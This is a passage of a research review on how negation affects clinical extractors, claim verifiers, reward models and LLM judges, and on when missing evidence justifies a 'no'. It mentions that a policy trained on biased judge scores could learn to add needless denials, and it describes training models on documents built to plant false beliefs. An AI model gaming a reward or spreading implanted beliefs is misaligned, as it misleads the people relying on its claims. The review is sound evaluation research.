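- The MiPACQ corpus mixes Mayo Clinic notes with questions from doctors and articles from Medpedia, an online medical encyclopedia.
- The NegEx test set contains sentences from 120 Pittsburgh reports of six types.

The researchers ran a standard version of NegEx on all four without changing its rules. They also trained a classifier, which used the words near a finding, a list of cues and the grammar of the sentence. Human annotators had already marked the findings, so the systems only had to decide whether each one was negated. The F1 scores, in percent, were:

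| System | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules, unchanged | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| Classifier, best single other corpus | 74.7 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Classifier, all three other corpora | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Classifier, same corpus | 93.5 | 93.6 | 73.6 | – |
| Classifier, all four corpora | 89.7 | 92.6 | 75.3 | – |

NegEx scored 95.3 on sentences from the hospital where it was developed and 62.3 on SHARP. The trained classifier also did worse on records from sources it had not been trained on. It scored 93.6 on i2b2 after training on other i2b2 records, but at most 83.9 without them. The SHARP figures are less certain because the SHARP test portion contained only 48 negated findings, compared with 3,609 for i2b2.

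More training data did not solve the problem. A classifier trained on i2b2 alone scored 95.4 on the NegEx test set, but adding the other two corpora cut this to 69.9. Performance on SHARP and MiPACQ stopped improving once the researchers used about a fifth of the i2b2 data for training. They also tried a method that learns general and corpus-specific patterns together. It scored 97.9 on SHARP, but it too requires labelled examples from the target corpus.

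Part of the drop comes from different definitions. The i2b2 annotators labelled "afebrile" as an absent problem, while the other three projects counted a negation only if a separate word expressed it. The projects also disagreed about which words belong to a finding and which kinds of finding to mark. Wu and colleagues examined the length and type of the findings and the wording around them, but none of these fully explained the results. A nearby "no" was the most useful clue in every corpus, so the easy cases were similar across corpora.

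They distinguish two properties that a single benchmark score mixes up. A system is *optimizable* if people can get a high score on a particular collection by adding rules or labelled examples from it. It is *generalizable* if it scores well on text that nobody tuned it for. They found negation detection easy to optimize but hard to generalize. A factuality grader has to handle answers on any subject, so scores obtained without training data from the target corpus are a better guide to how well it is likely to perform.

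Skeppstedt (2011), in *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, translated NegEx into Swedish and found about the same recall as in English (81.9%), but precision fell from 84.5% to 75.2%. The Swedish sentences came from the part of the record where doctors weigh up diagnoses, and a fifth of the wrong "absent" labels involved statements that the annotators considered ambiguous, with phrases such as "not certain". Every "absent" label triggered by a Swedish word for "non-" was wrong, because the word appeared in names like "non-allergic asthma", a disease the patient did have. Skeppstedt also cites an evaluation of the English version on pathology reports, in which precision ranged from 19% to 84% depending on the section of the report.

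### Rules, trained classifiers and large models

Neural networks have since improved on the rules, most clearly where the writing is informal. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (van Es, Reteig and colleagues, 2023) compared a Dutch version of ConText with two neural networks on 12,419 medical terms, of which 14% were negated. RobBERT, a Dutch language model that the researchers trained further on labelled records, was the better network. Its overall F1 was 0.944, compared with 0.857 for the rules. The scores were closer on radiology reports, at 0.961 for RobBERT and 0.932 for the rules. On general practitioners' notes, which are brief and loosely written, RobBERT scored 0.931 and the rules 0.732.

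Many of the rules' errors came from note-taking habits that the rules didn't cover. Dutch doctors often write a minus sign after a symptom to mean that it is absent, and this accounted for 27% of the negations that the rules missed. Adding the minus sign as a cue would create new errors, since the same character is a hyphen in "infection-induced disease". RobBERT also had trouble with the minus sign. The researchers trained and tested both networks on different parts of the same collection, so the scores don't show how well the networks would do elsewhere.

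Su, Babore and Kahn (2024), in *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, ran the kind of test that Wu and colleagues had called for. They ran two existing systems on 984 reports from an American hospital network and checked 2,800 randomly chosen terms by hand. One system was medspaCy, free software that implements the ConText rules. The other was CAN-BERT, a language model already trained on other hospitals' records, including the i2b2 data. CAN-BERT belongs to the BERT family of models, which classify text rather than write it and are much smaller than the models now usually called "large language models".

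| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| medspaCy | 0.356 | 0.795 | 0.492 |
| CAN-BERT | 0.768 | 0.785 | 0.777 |

The two systems found about the same share of the negations, but medspaCy also wrongly labelled 569 terms as negated. Some of these errors may come from the annotation rules. The annotators counted "No clear pneumothorax" as not negated because it expresses uncertainty, whereas a rule triggered by "no" will label the pneumothorax absent. Su and colleagues don't report how many of the 569 errors were of this kind.

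The Dutch researchers also used medspaCy, which had a precision of 0.901 on their radiology reports. Their cue list probably included some changes its developers had made for that same collection. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in language, terms and annotation rules, but it fits the pattern Wu and colleagues found. So does CAN-BERT's F1 of 0.777, which is well below what similar models reach on text like their training data.

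These results count against the view in *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) that there is no clear evidence of statistical methods outperforming ConText. Rules can still be useful in a larger system. In *Negation recognition in clinical natural language processing*, Argüello-González, Aquino-Esperanza and colleagues (2023) put a Spanish version of NegEx in front of a small neural network, which examined only the findings that the rules had left as affirmed. On an outside collection of Spanish records, this raised recall from 0.76 to 0.93. The reported precision of 1.00 is uninformative because every finding in that test was negated or speculative, so false alarms were impossible. On the company's new records, which included affirmed findings, the combined system had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.83.

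The most recent of these comparisons uses large language models both to label reports and to teach other models. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 radiology reports from three branches of a hospital group in Taiwan. The task was to delete every statement that did not point to an abnormal finding. The researchers checked whether twelve alert words, such as "fracture" and "pneumothorax", had been correctly kept or removed in 1,200 test reports.

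They gave three large models ten worked examples each and scored their output directly. They also had the large models label the 4,200 training reports and trained three small models on those labels, a technique known as knowledge distillation. For comparison, they trained the same small models on human labels. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the labels | Large model itself | ALBERT | BERT | Bio_ClinicalBERT |
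|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 0.977 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.949 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.957 | 0.970 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.967 |

The best small models were trained on human labels. GPT-5.3 Chat was clearly the strongest of the three large models, but across all the training runs, small models trained on its labels had no statistically significant advantage over those trained on labels from the other two.

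The averages don't show a large loss on negations written in shorthand, such as a minus sign in brackets before "metastasis", which radiologists often use. GPT-5.3 Chat caught 97% of these, as did BERT after training on human labels, but BERT caught only 66% after training on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels. Models trained on another model's labels can also learn its mistakes. The researchers looked at 29 cases that ALBERT got right after training on human labels and wrong after training on GPT-5.3 Chat's. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same error in 13 of them.

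The reason to accept this is that ALBERT is much cheaper to run. GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost about $21.80 to process the 1,200 test reports, while ALBERT took 57 seconds and cost one cent. At those rates, a million reports would cost about $18,000 with GPT-5.3 Chat and $8 with ALBERT. The difference matters for a reward that has to score answers throughout training.

All the reports came from one hospital group, so the scores again come from a test on familiar text. The labels also suit hospital alerts better than fact-checking. The researchers put "no fracture" in the same class as statements that a scan was too blurred to assess for a fracture, since neither should set off an alert. A fact-checking grader that merged the two would treat an inconclusive scan as showing no fracture.

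### What carries over to a general grader

The most useful idea is to store the status of a claim separately from its content. An extractor that outputs "effusion" in one field and "absent" in another can't lose the negation just by shortening a sentence, and a program can check that the second field is never empty. ConText's separate fields for time and person are also worth copying, because one statement can be negated, historical and about someone else at once. Its defaults are riskier, because a finding stays "affirmed" whenever ConText misses a cue, so an overlooked "no" becomes a positive claim. A general extractor would do better to mark such cases as unclear.

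Recording the scope also helps reviewers spot wrong boundaries without reconstructing how the extractor reached its answer. For example, the output could show that "denies" covers both "fever" and "chest pain". The clinical labels have no field for limits such as "known" or "on this scan", so a general grader would need to add one.

The testing methods also carry over to factuality checking. Wu and colleagues' results are a reason to hold out whole collections of text, such as all the encyclopedia articles or all the answers about law, and to report scores for negated claims on each. An average over a random sample from familiar sources would probably be much higher than the grader's score on a new subject.

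The high scores are unlikely to carry over to general prose, because much clinical writing is formulaic. Elkin and colleagues' program found 99.4% of the negations in the part of the record where doctors go through a symptom checklist, but only 64.7% in the part that discusses problems and diagnoses. The encyclopedia material in MiPACQ is probably the closest to general prose in any of these studies. No system in Wu and colleagues' comparison scored above 75.3 on MiPACQ, even with training data from it, though the test portion was small and mixed several kinds of text.

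Clinical methods also depend on knowing in advance what to look for. NegEx needs a list of findings before it can label anything, and Weng and colleagues scored only twelve words. In "no trial has tested this drug", the absent thing is an event connecting a trial with a drug, and nobody can list all such events beforehand. Other sentences don't fit a single status. In "Not every trial found a benefit", four words separate "not" from "benefit", so NegEx's rule would label the benefit absent if the word were on its list. But the sentence could be true even if most trials found one. A current large language model would very likely read this correctly, but none of these comparisons tested such sentences.

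A single misreading also matters less in hospital records, which tend to mention the same condition several times. Chapman, Chu and Dowling report that ConText caused 22 of the 51 errors in a larger system that decided whether patients had certain conditions. The system still agreed closely with physicians, and the researchers suggest that repeated mentions made up for many of the mistakes. A factuality grader usually judges each claim once, so a misread negation directly affects the score.

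All of these methods label what a text asserts, whether or not it is true. NegEx correctly labels the effusion in the example note as absent, even though the X-ray shows one. To find the error, a grader has to label the record too and compare the labels. Some rewards for radiology models are based on this comparison, using the CheXpert labeler. The effusion is labeled "absent" in the note and "present" in the record, which is a contradiction. The record yields no label for chest pain, and neither NegEx nor ConText has a rule for whether that means absent or unknown.

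## Whether verifiers and reward models register the word "not"

If the extractor works correctly, the verifier receives the claim "There is no effusion" together with the X-ray report that shows an effusion. It should reject the claim. A verifier that ignored "no" would find an effusion in both texts and accept the claim.

A verifier that ignored negation completely would give the same verdict on every claim and its negation. When the evidence settles which is true, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the verifier would score exactly 50% on such matched pairs.

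### Early evidence

The original BERT, an early language model, came close to ignoring the word "not". *What BERT is not* (2019) tested it on filling in missing words. BERT always gave the true completion a higher probability than a false one in sentences like "A robin is a ___", but always gave the false completion the higher probability in sentences like "A robin is not a ___".

Entailment models are closer to verifiers because they decide whether one text follows from another. Chausson and Ross (2024), in *Detecting Statements in Text*, used a version of the BART model to find climate-sceptical claims in newspaper and social media excerpts. They suspected that some false matches came from texts with the opposite meaning, such as "Glaciers are vanishing" matched with "Glaciers are not vanishing". So they wrote a negated version of each claim and counted a claim as present only if it scored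 higher than its negation.

The new rule raised precision by only 0.02, to 0.73, and lowered recall by 0.01, to 0.66. If BART had scored claims and their negations alike, the rule would have thrown out many correct matches at random, and recall would probably have dropped much further. BART apparently distinguished most of these claims from their negations, and most of its false matches had some other cause.

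### Checking negated claims against evidence

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, ran the test closest to what a verifier does. They took texts that other researchers had labelled as faithful or hallucinated (containing false or unsupported content) and used GPT-4o to add one "not" to each, making true texts false and false texts true. After automatic checks and their own reading, they kept 1,950 matched pairs. Four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, judged both versions.

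Negation lowered the models' scores in 23 of 24 comparisons. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on dialogue answers, for example, fell from 78% to 45%. The largest part of the test had 600 true and 600 false negated texts:

| Model | False negated texts correctly rejected | True negated texts correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 6% |

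A verifier that ignored "not" would do badly in both columns. These models did badly only in the second, so they seem to have noticed the negation and treated it as a reason to reject the text. They correctly accepted the original versions about four times as often as the negated ones.

Some of those rejections may have other causes. Adding "not" to a wrong answer often produces a true statement that doesn't answer the question. If the question is which industry a musician works in, "He is not a chef" is true but unhelpful. A verifier that receives only a claim and evidence wouldn't reject the statement for that reason, but it would still have to decide what to do when the evidence doesn't mention chefs.

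Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. It raised Qwen3's accuracy on these 1,200 negated texts from 42% to 53%, but Llama 3 stayed at 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

Models can also lean towards "false" for reasons unrelated to negation. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, took yes/no questions with a passage of evidence and turned each into two statements, one saying that the answer was yes and the other that it was no. Judging either statement takes the same knowledge, so a neutral model should make about as many mistakes on the true ones as on the false ones. Leaving out replies of "unknown", the errors were:

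| Model | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself by rejecting both statements in a pair. These models are old, and not all verifiers err toward rejection. When ChatGPT served as FActScore's verifier, most of its mistakes were claims it wrongly accepted. A test of negation therefore also needs positive claims, to measure how readily the verifier labels claims false in general.

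### Where to put the negation

The wording of the verifier's question can matter as much as the wording of the claim. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) put yes/no questions to 29 models and compared two negative phrasings. Average accuracy was 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Capable models were affected too, with gaps of 61.1 points for Claude Sonnet and 59.1 for Claude Opus. Part of the problem is ambiguity in English, because people also use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, and a "yes" could mean the opposite of what the test expects.

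Image graders show a similar drop with less ambiguous wording. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models' judgements of 600 generated images with people's. When a prompt asked for a non-wooden bench, for example, the researchers asked the models either whether the bench was wooden, where "no" was the right answer, or whether it was non-wooden. For all eight models, agreement with people beyond chance was lower when the question contained the negation, by 1.3 to 18.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, dropped from 74.3 to 66.5.

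A text grader could avoid negated questions in the same way. To check "There is no effusion", it would test "There is an effusion" against the evidence and then reverse the verdict in code. This requires three labels, because the reversal should swap "supported" and "refuted" but leave "insufficient" unchanged. With only two labels, "not supported" would become "supported", so a record that never mentions an effusion would count as evidence that there was none.

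### Newer models repeat the excluded answer

In the most recent large test, models answer questions instead of checking claims. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of prompts, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question. The negated prompts used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

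The researchers kept only the cases where a model had answered the original question correctly. They measured how often it gave the same answer to the negated version, where that answer is always wrong. The questions came from six existing benchmarks, two each for general facts, reasoning about relations between people and things, and questions about images.

| Model | Facts | Reasoning | Images | Average |
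|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 44% | 25% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41% | 49% | 29% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 46% | 56% | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 54% | 49% | 53% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 56% | 52% | – | 54% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73% | 49% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 71% | – | 71% |

Within the Gemma family, larger models made fewer of these errors. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were not clearly better than the best open ones. The more confident models were in their original answer, the more often they repeated it instead of excluding it.

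These figures probably overstate how often the same models would misread a claim. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might reasonably take "not" for a typing error. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but deliberately kept unnatural ones. A verifier also has an easier task because it only has to choose a verdict, not name another city.

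### How the negation gets lost

Two groups looked inside models to find out why they fail. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used 648 pairs of sentences, such as "An animal that can fly is a ___" and the same sentence with "cannot". Each pair has two candidate answers: $y_+$, which is right for the positive sentence $P_+$, and $y_-$, which is right for the negated sentence $P_-$. Before choosing a word, a model gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit. Let $D(P)$ be the score of $y_-$ minus the score of $y_+$ after sentence $P$. The researchers asked two questions:

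$$\text{Is the answer correct?}\quad D(P_-) > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{Does negation have the right effect?}\quad D(P_-) > D(P_+)$$

Suppose a model scores "bird" 6 points above "dog" after "can fly" and 1 point above it after "cannot fly". The negation has moved the scores in the right direction, but the model still outputs "bird".

Six open-weight models were 92% to 97% accurate on positive sentences but only 45% to 58% accurate on negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Yet negation moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs.

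Zhou and colleagues trace much of the failure to attention heads in the later layers. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and some of these heads promote words that merely go with the topic, such as "bird" with "fly". Blocking attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. The researchers used the same sentences to choose the best place to start blocking, so these figures somewhat overstate the gains.

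Yoon and colleagues describe the process in more detail. In the models they examined, the effect of "not" first reaches the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of") and then the end of the prompt. There it causes three changes:

- Heads that retrieve the original answer become less active.
- Other heads strengthen the general category, such as cities.
- Individual neurons promote a favourite member of that category, such as Paris.

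The model weakens "Madrid" and strengthens an answer it favours, but never treats "Madrid" as something to rule out. This works only if the shift is large enough and the favoured answer isn't Madrid itself. In one attention head of Gemma 3 12B, attention to the words behind the original answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed.

The two groups blame different components, and both explanations could be partly right. They agree that the models react to the negation, but often too weakly to change the output. This is some reason to expect training to help. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift further away from answers it was more confident in. It then changed its answer on 97% of negated questions from the training benchmark, up from 58%, and on 85% of those from the other five benchmarks, up from 47%. General ability barely changed.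 They didn't test whether the trained model also became better at checking negated claims.

### Training on text that labels claims false

Training can also go wrong when the text contains false claims marked as false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models came to believe false statements in their training documents even when the documents clearly signaled that the statements were false. These signals weakened the belief only for the most outlandish statements.

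Mayne and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with much stronger warnings and named it Negation Neglect. They wrote documents about six invented claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document opened and closed with several sentences saying the story was false. They then trained Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on these documents and asked it 50 questions about each claim.

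Before training, 2.5% of the model's answers treated the claims as true. After training on documents that warned the claims were false, 88.6% did, compared with 92.4% after training on documents without warnings. Repeating the warning around every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. When the same documents were put in the prompt instead, the figure was only 15.3%. The model could interpret the warnings in its prompt, but training on them didn't teach it that the claims were false.

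The position of the negation made a large difference to belief after training. When the documents put the negation inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres", belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

None of these experiments trained a verifier, so applying their results to verifiers is an inference. The risk seems greatest for a verifier trained on whole fact-checking articles, which often describe a rumour at length and label it false elsewhere. Such a verifier might learn the rumour as true and later accept it, especially if it skips the search when it is confident, as FaStfact does.

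The risk is probably much lower if the verifier gets the claim in its prompt and is trained only to produce the verdict. A short experiment by Mayne and colleagues suggests this. They put a description of the false claim in the prompt and trained the model to write only the document that followed. The model did not come to treat the claim as true.

The position effect also matters if a developer turns a grader's records into training text and those records store assertion status in a separate field. "There is no effusion" would then be safer than "Effusion. Status: absent".

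### Evidence on reward models and judges

Almost everything so far concerns language models that answer questions or check claims. A reward model usually starts as one of these models. Developers then replace its next-word output with a single score and train it on people's choices between answers. It may therefore have the same weaknesses, but the extra training could reduce them or add new ones.

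The most direct evidence on text reward models is about style. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which chatbots overuse. They reordered the phrase in existing answers to "Y, not X", which still asserts Y and rejects X, and had five reward models score both versions. When the answer didn't need the contrast, three of the five scored "not X, but Y" higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons that weren't ties. One had a weaker preference for it, and one favored "Y, not X".

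These reward models clearly react to how a negation is phrased. This comparison can't show whether they detect when a negation makes an answer false, because both versions are equally true.

Peng and colleagues also asked two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, to compare the original answers with versions that kept only Y. Both favoured the originals on average, though GPT-6.1-sol did so only slightly. Neither judge's preference depended on whether the context gave a reason to reject X. A policy trained on such scores could learn to deny things that nobody had suggested, and each denial would give the extractor another negated claim.

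General robustness tests for reward models don't measure sensitivity to negation. *reWordBench* (2025) makes changes that shouldn't affect the ranking of two answers, and *Reward Auditor* (2025) varies features such as punctuation, length and formatting. Adding "not" changes which answer is right, so a reward model could pass tests of this kind and still be insensitive to negation.

A direct test would give the reward model two answers, "There is an effusion" and "There is no effusion", once with an X-ray report that shows an effusion and once with a report that rules it out. The model should give the higher score to whichever answer matches the report. A model that always scored the same wording higher would be right exactly half the time.

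Elfatairy and colleagues tested scores of this general type on images. They compared six automatic scores with human labels. Some of the scores measure how well an image matches its prompt, and others were trained as rewards. They conclude that these scores don't distinguish images that satisfy a negated requirement from images that violate it. Reward models for text may have the same problem, but this is weak evidence because the image scores work quite differently.

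*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) more directly tested judges that apply written criteria. It took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with grading criteria, and reversed the meaning of a criterion while leaving the answer unchanged. The judge's verdict should have reversed too, but it did so for only 16.8% of answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those written by a Llama model.

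Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. If "advises seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors fails both criteria. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the result depends on how often it produced such opposites instead of exact negations. Still, a failure rate of 68% to 83% is high enough that the judge probably missed many real reversals.

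None of these experiments include the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, appear only in the comparison of Mandarin phrasing. The clearest failures at checking claims come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Those failures are still relevant to training, where speed and cost favour small models, but they are much less informative about a grader built on a leading model.

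## Deciding when missing evidence justifies a negative answer

Even a verifier that interprets "no" correctly can have trouble checking "He has no known drug allergies", because the example record doesn't mention allergies. Most absence claims pose this problem, since sources seldom record what didn't happen. The verifier has to judge whether the thing being denied would have appeared in its evidence if it existed.

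### The coverage condition

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set out when silence justifies a "no". Let $S(q)$ be the scope of the question, meaning everything it asks about, and let $S(E)$ be the scope that the evidence $E$ describes. A "no" requires all of the following:

1. Nothing in $E$ supports a "yes".
2. $E$ is complete for its own scope, $S(E)$.
3. That scope contains the scope of the question: $S(q) \subseteq S(E)$.

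If nothing supports a "yes" but the evidence is incomplete or covers the wrong scope, the right answer is "unknown". For a grader checking the claim that no $x$ exists in $S(q)$, this becomes:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{refuted} & \text{if } E \text{ shows an } x \text{ in } S(q) \\ \text{supported} & \text{if } E \text{ shows none, is complete for } S(E), \text{ and } S(q) \subseteq S(E) \\ \text{insufficient} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

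One counterexample refutes an absence claim, however patchy the evidence. Supporting the claim takes complete evidence, unless a source states the negative outright.

The researchers illustrate the condition with an invented conference. The question is whether any MLConf 2024 paper, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The evidence is a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles are the same in all three versions, and only the description of the list changes:

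| Where the titles come from | Complete for its own scope? | Covers all tracks? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | no | yes | unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | yes | yes | no |
| Official index of the main track | yes | no | unknown |

The search may have missed a matching paper, and the main-track index wouldn't list one from another track. That index would justify a "no" if the question were only about the main track, so whether a source is complete enough also depends on the question.

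A grader that relies on web search usually can't confirm that something doesn't exist. VeriScore's search results, for example, can refute "no trial has tested this drug" by including a trial, but they can't show that no such trial exists.

### Testing whether models notice coverage

The same researchers built the CROWN-QA benchmark to test whether models apply this condition. Its evidence never supports a "yes", so the model only has to choose between "no" and "unknown".

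The synthetic part has 2,500 matched pairs about student records, grant rules, drug contraindications, legal rules and catalogues such as conference proceedings. Both versions in a pair have the same question and the same listed facts. In one version the evidence covers the question completely. In the other it is either partial or complete for the wrong scope, with 1,250 pairs of each kind. The descriptions express coverage in four ways:

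- **Explicit:** the text states that the list is complete.
- **Paraphrased:** the text uses a phrase such as "the official registry of all" the items in question.
- **Implicit:** only the kind of source gives a clue. A "master index" counts as complete and a "highlights digest" as partial.
- **Misleading:** the text prominently mentions a complete source, but this doesn't establish that the evidence shown covers the question.

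Over-closure is the error of answering "no" when the evidence doesn't justify it, and under-closure is the error of answering "unknown" when complete evidence justifies a "no". A model that always answered "no" would have 100% over-closure and no under-closure, and would never get both versions of a pair right.

The researchers tested three fairly inexpensive models with seven prompts. Each cell gives the over-closure rate and then the under-closure rate, in percent:

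| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Coverage rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule and "unknown" when in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule and a second look | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
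| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate and reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

Without the rule, all three models answered "certified negative" when the correct label was "unknown" more often than they made the opposite error. They got both versions right in 43%, 48% and 23% of pairs. The prompt without the rule was a slightly unfair test because it didn't define the two labels. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the figures rose to 68%, 80% and 71%.

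Without the rule, Haiku answered "no" to both versions in 68% of the pairs with partial evidence, but in 13% of the pairs where the evidence had the wrong scope.

Most of the remaining errors came from implicit descriptions. This table covers the pairs with partial evidence, using the rule and step-by-step reasoning. It gives the percentage of pairs in which the model got both versions right:

| How the text expresses coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
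|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 94.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Paraphrased | 97.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Implicit | 8.7 | 15.1 | 6.4 |
| Misleading | 33.3 | 75.6 | 61.5 |

The models applied the rule almost perfectly when the text described the source's coverage. When they had to infer coverage from the kind of source, they usually treated the source as complete, so they answered correctly for 92% to 99% of the complete sources but only 7% to 22% of the partial ones.

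The labels come from how the researchers generated the examples, so a reader could dispute some of them. "System of record", for instance, doesn't strictly guarantee a complete list. The labels on the partial sources are harder to dispute, because someone who isn't sure whether an "activity feed" lists everything should still answer "unknown". The models' "no" was therefore wrong either way.

### What prompting and the certificate changed

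Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one type of error with the other. Qwen's over-closure fell from 26.9% to 13.0%, but its under-closure more than doubled. Asking the models to review their answers shifted Qwen further in the same direction but shifted Gemma towards more over-closure.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the overall scores but lowered accuracy in some cases. Compared with the rule alone, it raised Qwen's accuracy by 8.9 points on complete evidence but lowered it by 11.1 points on evidence with the wrong scope.

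The certificate is a structured answer in which the model first describes the scope of the question, then describes the scope and completeness of the evidence, and finally states whether the evidence completely covers the question. Code turns that last statement into "no" or "unknown". Compared with the rule alone, the certificate reduced Qwen's over-closure by 6.6 points and Haiku's under-closure by 8.7 points, with little change in the other error for either model. But it raised Gemma's over-closure by 11 points. When the descriptions were misleading, adding step-by-step reasoning to the certificate lowered accuracy on partial evidence by about 30 points for Qwen and 37 for Haiku, but raised it by 20 for Gemma.

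The certificate shows where an answer went wrong. A script compared each field of the incorrect certificates with the right answer and recorded the first mismatch. The description of the evidence was the first error in 50% of Qwen's incorrect certificates, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's. The models therefore tended to misjudge what the source covered more often than they misread the question or drew the wrong conclusion from a correct description. These shares are inexact because the script may have rejected some correct descriptions that were unusually worded.

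### Coverage in real documents

The other part of CROWN-QA has 533 sets of three cases made from real documents. Of these, 266 use the proceedings of language-technology conferences and 267 use American drug labels.

One drug-label question asks whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model receives either the full section, one complete subsection, or the "Highlights" page, which carries a notice that it doesn't include everything. None of these texts contains the phrase, but only the full section justifies a "no".

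For the proceedings, the model sees every title from two collections, every title from just one of them, or a selection from both. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and prompt | All titles from both ("no") | One collection only ("unknown") | Selection from both ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no rule | 35.0 | 93.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 88.7 | 99.6 | 66.5 |
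| Qwen, certificate | 93.2 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Haiku, no rule | 62.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100.0 | 98.1 | 27.8 |
| Haiku, certificate | 95.5 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma, no rule | 97.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100.0 | 93.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, certificate | 100.0 | 98.9 | 1.9 |

With the certificate, Qwen did well on all three kinds of evidence. The certificate helped Haiku and Gemma detect a missing collection, but they still treated a selection of titles as the full list. They did much better with the Highlights page and its notice. With the rule and reasoning, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" in 85% of those cases and Gemma in all of them.

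The researchers didn't test any of the leading models, which is the biggest gap in this evidence. A more capable model might infer more from the phrase "highlights digest".

### Treating all silence as "insufficient"

A grader can avoid judging how complete each source is by applying one rule to all of them. The verification prompt in *LLMpedia* has such a rule, under the heading "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence". If the evidence doesn't mention something, any claim about it is "insufficient", never "refuted". In one of the prompt's examples, the claim is that a school was founded in 1920. A source that dates the school to 1850 refutes the claim, while one that only describes its location and art courses is insufficient.

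The project also enforces the rule in code. If the verifier answers "refuted" but its explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention", the program changes the verdict to "insufficient". This happened to 2.3% of the initial "refuted" verdicts. Some mistakes probably remain. A human annotator who checked 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts but 82% of the "refuted" ones.

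The project checked a random sample of 1,000 articles written by gpt-5-mini, of which 567 were on subjects with a Wikipedia page. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims in those articles, refuted 1.2% and had too little information to judge the other 30.5%. The reported precision was 97.1%, which leaves out the claims that couldn't be judged. Counting those claims as refuted would have lowered it to about 68%, so this score depends far more on how missing evidence is treated than on how many claims Wikipedia contradicts.

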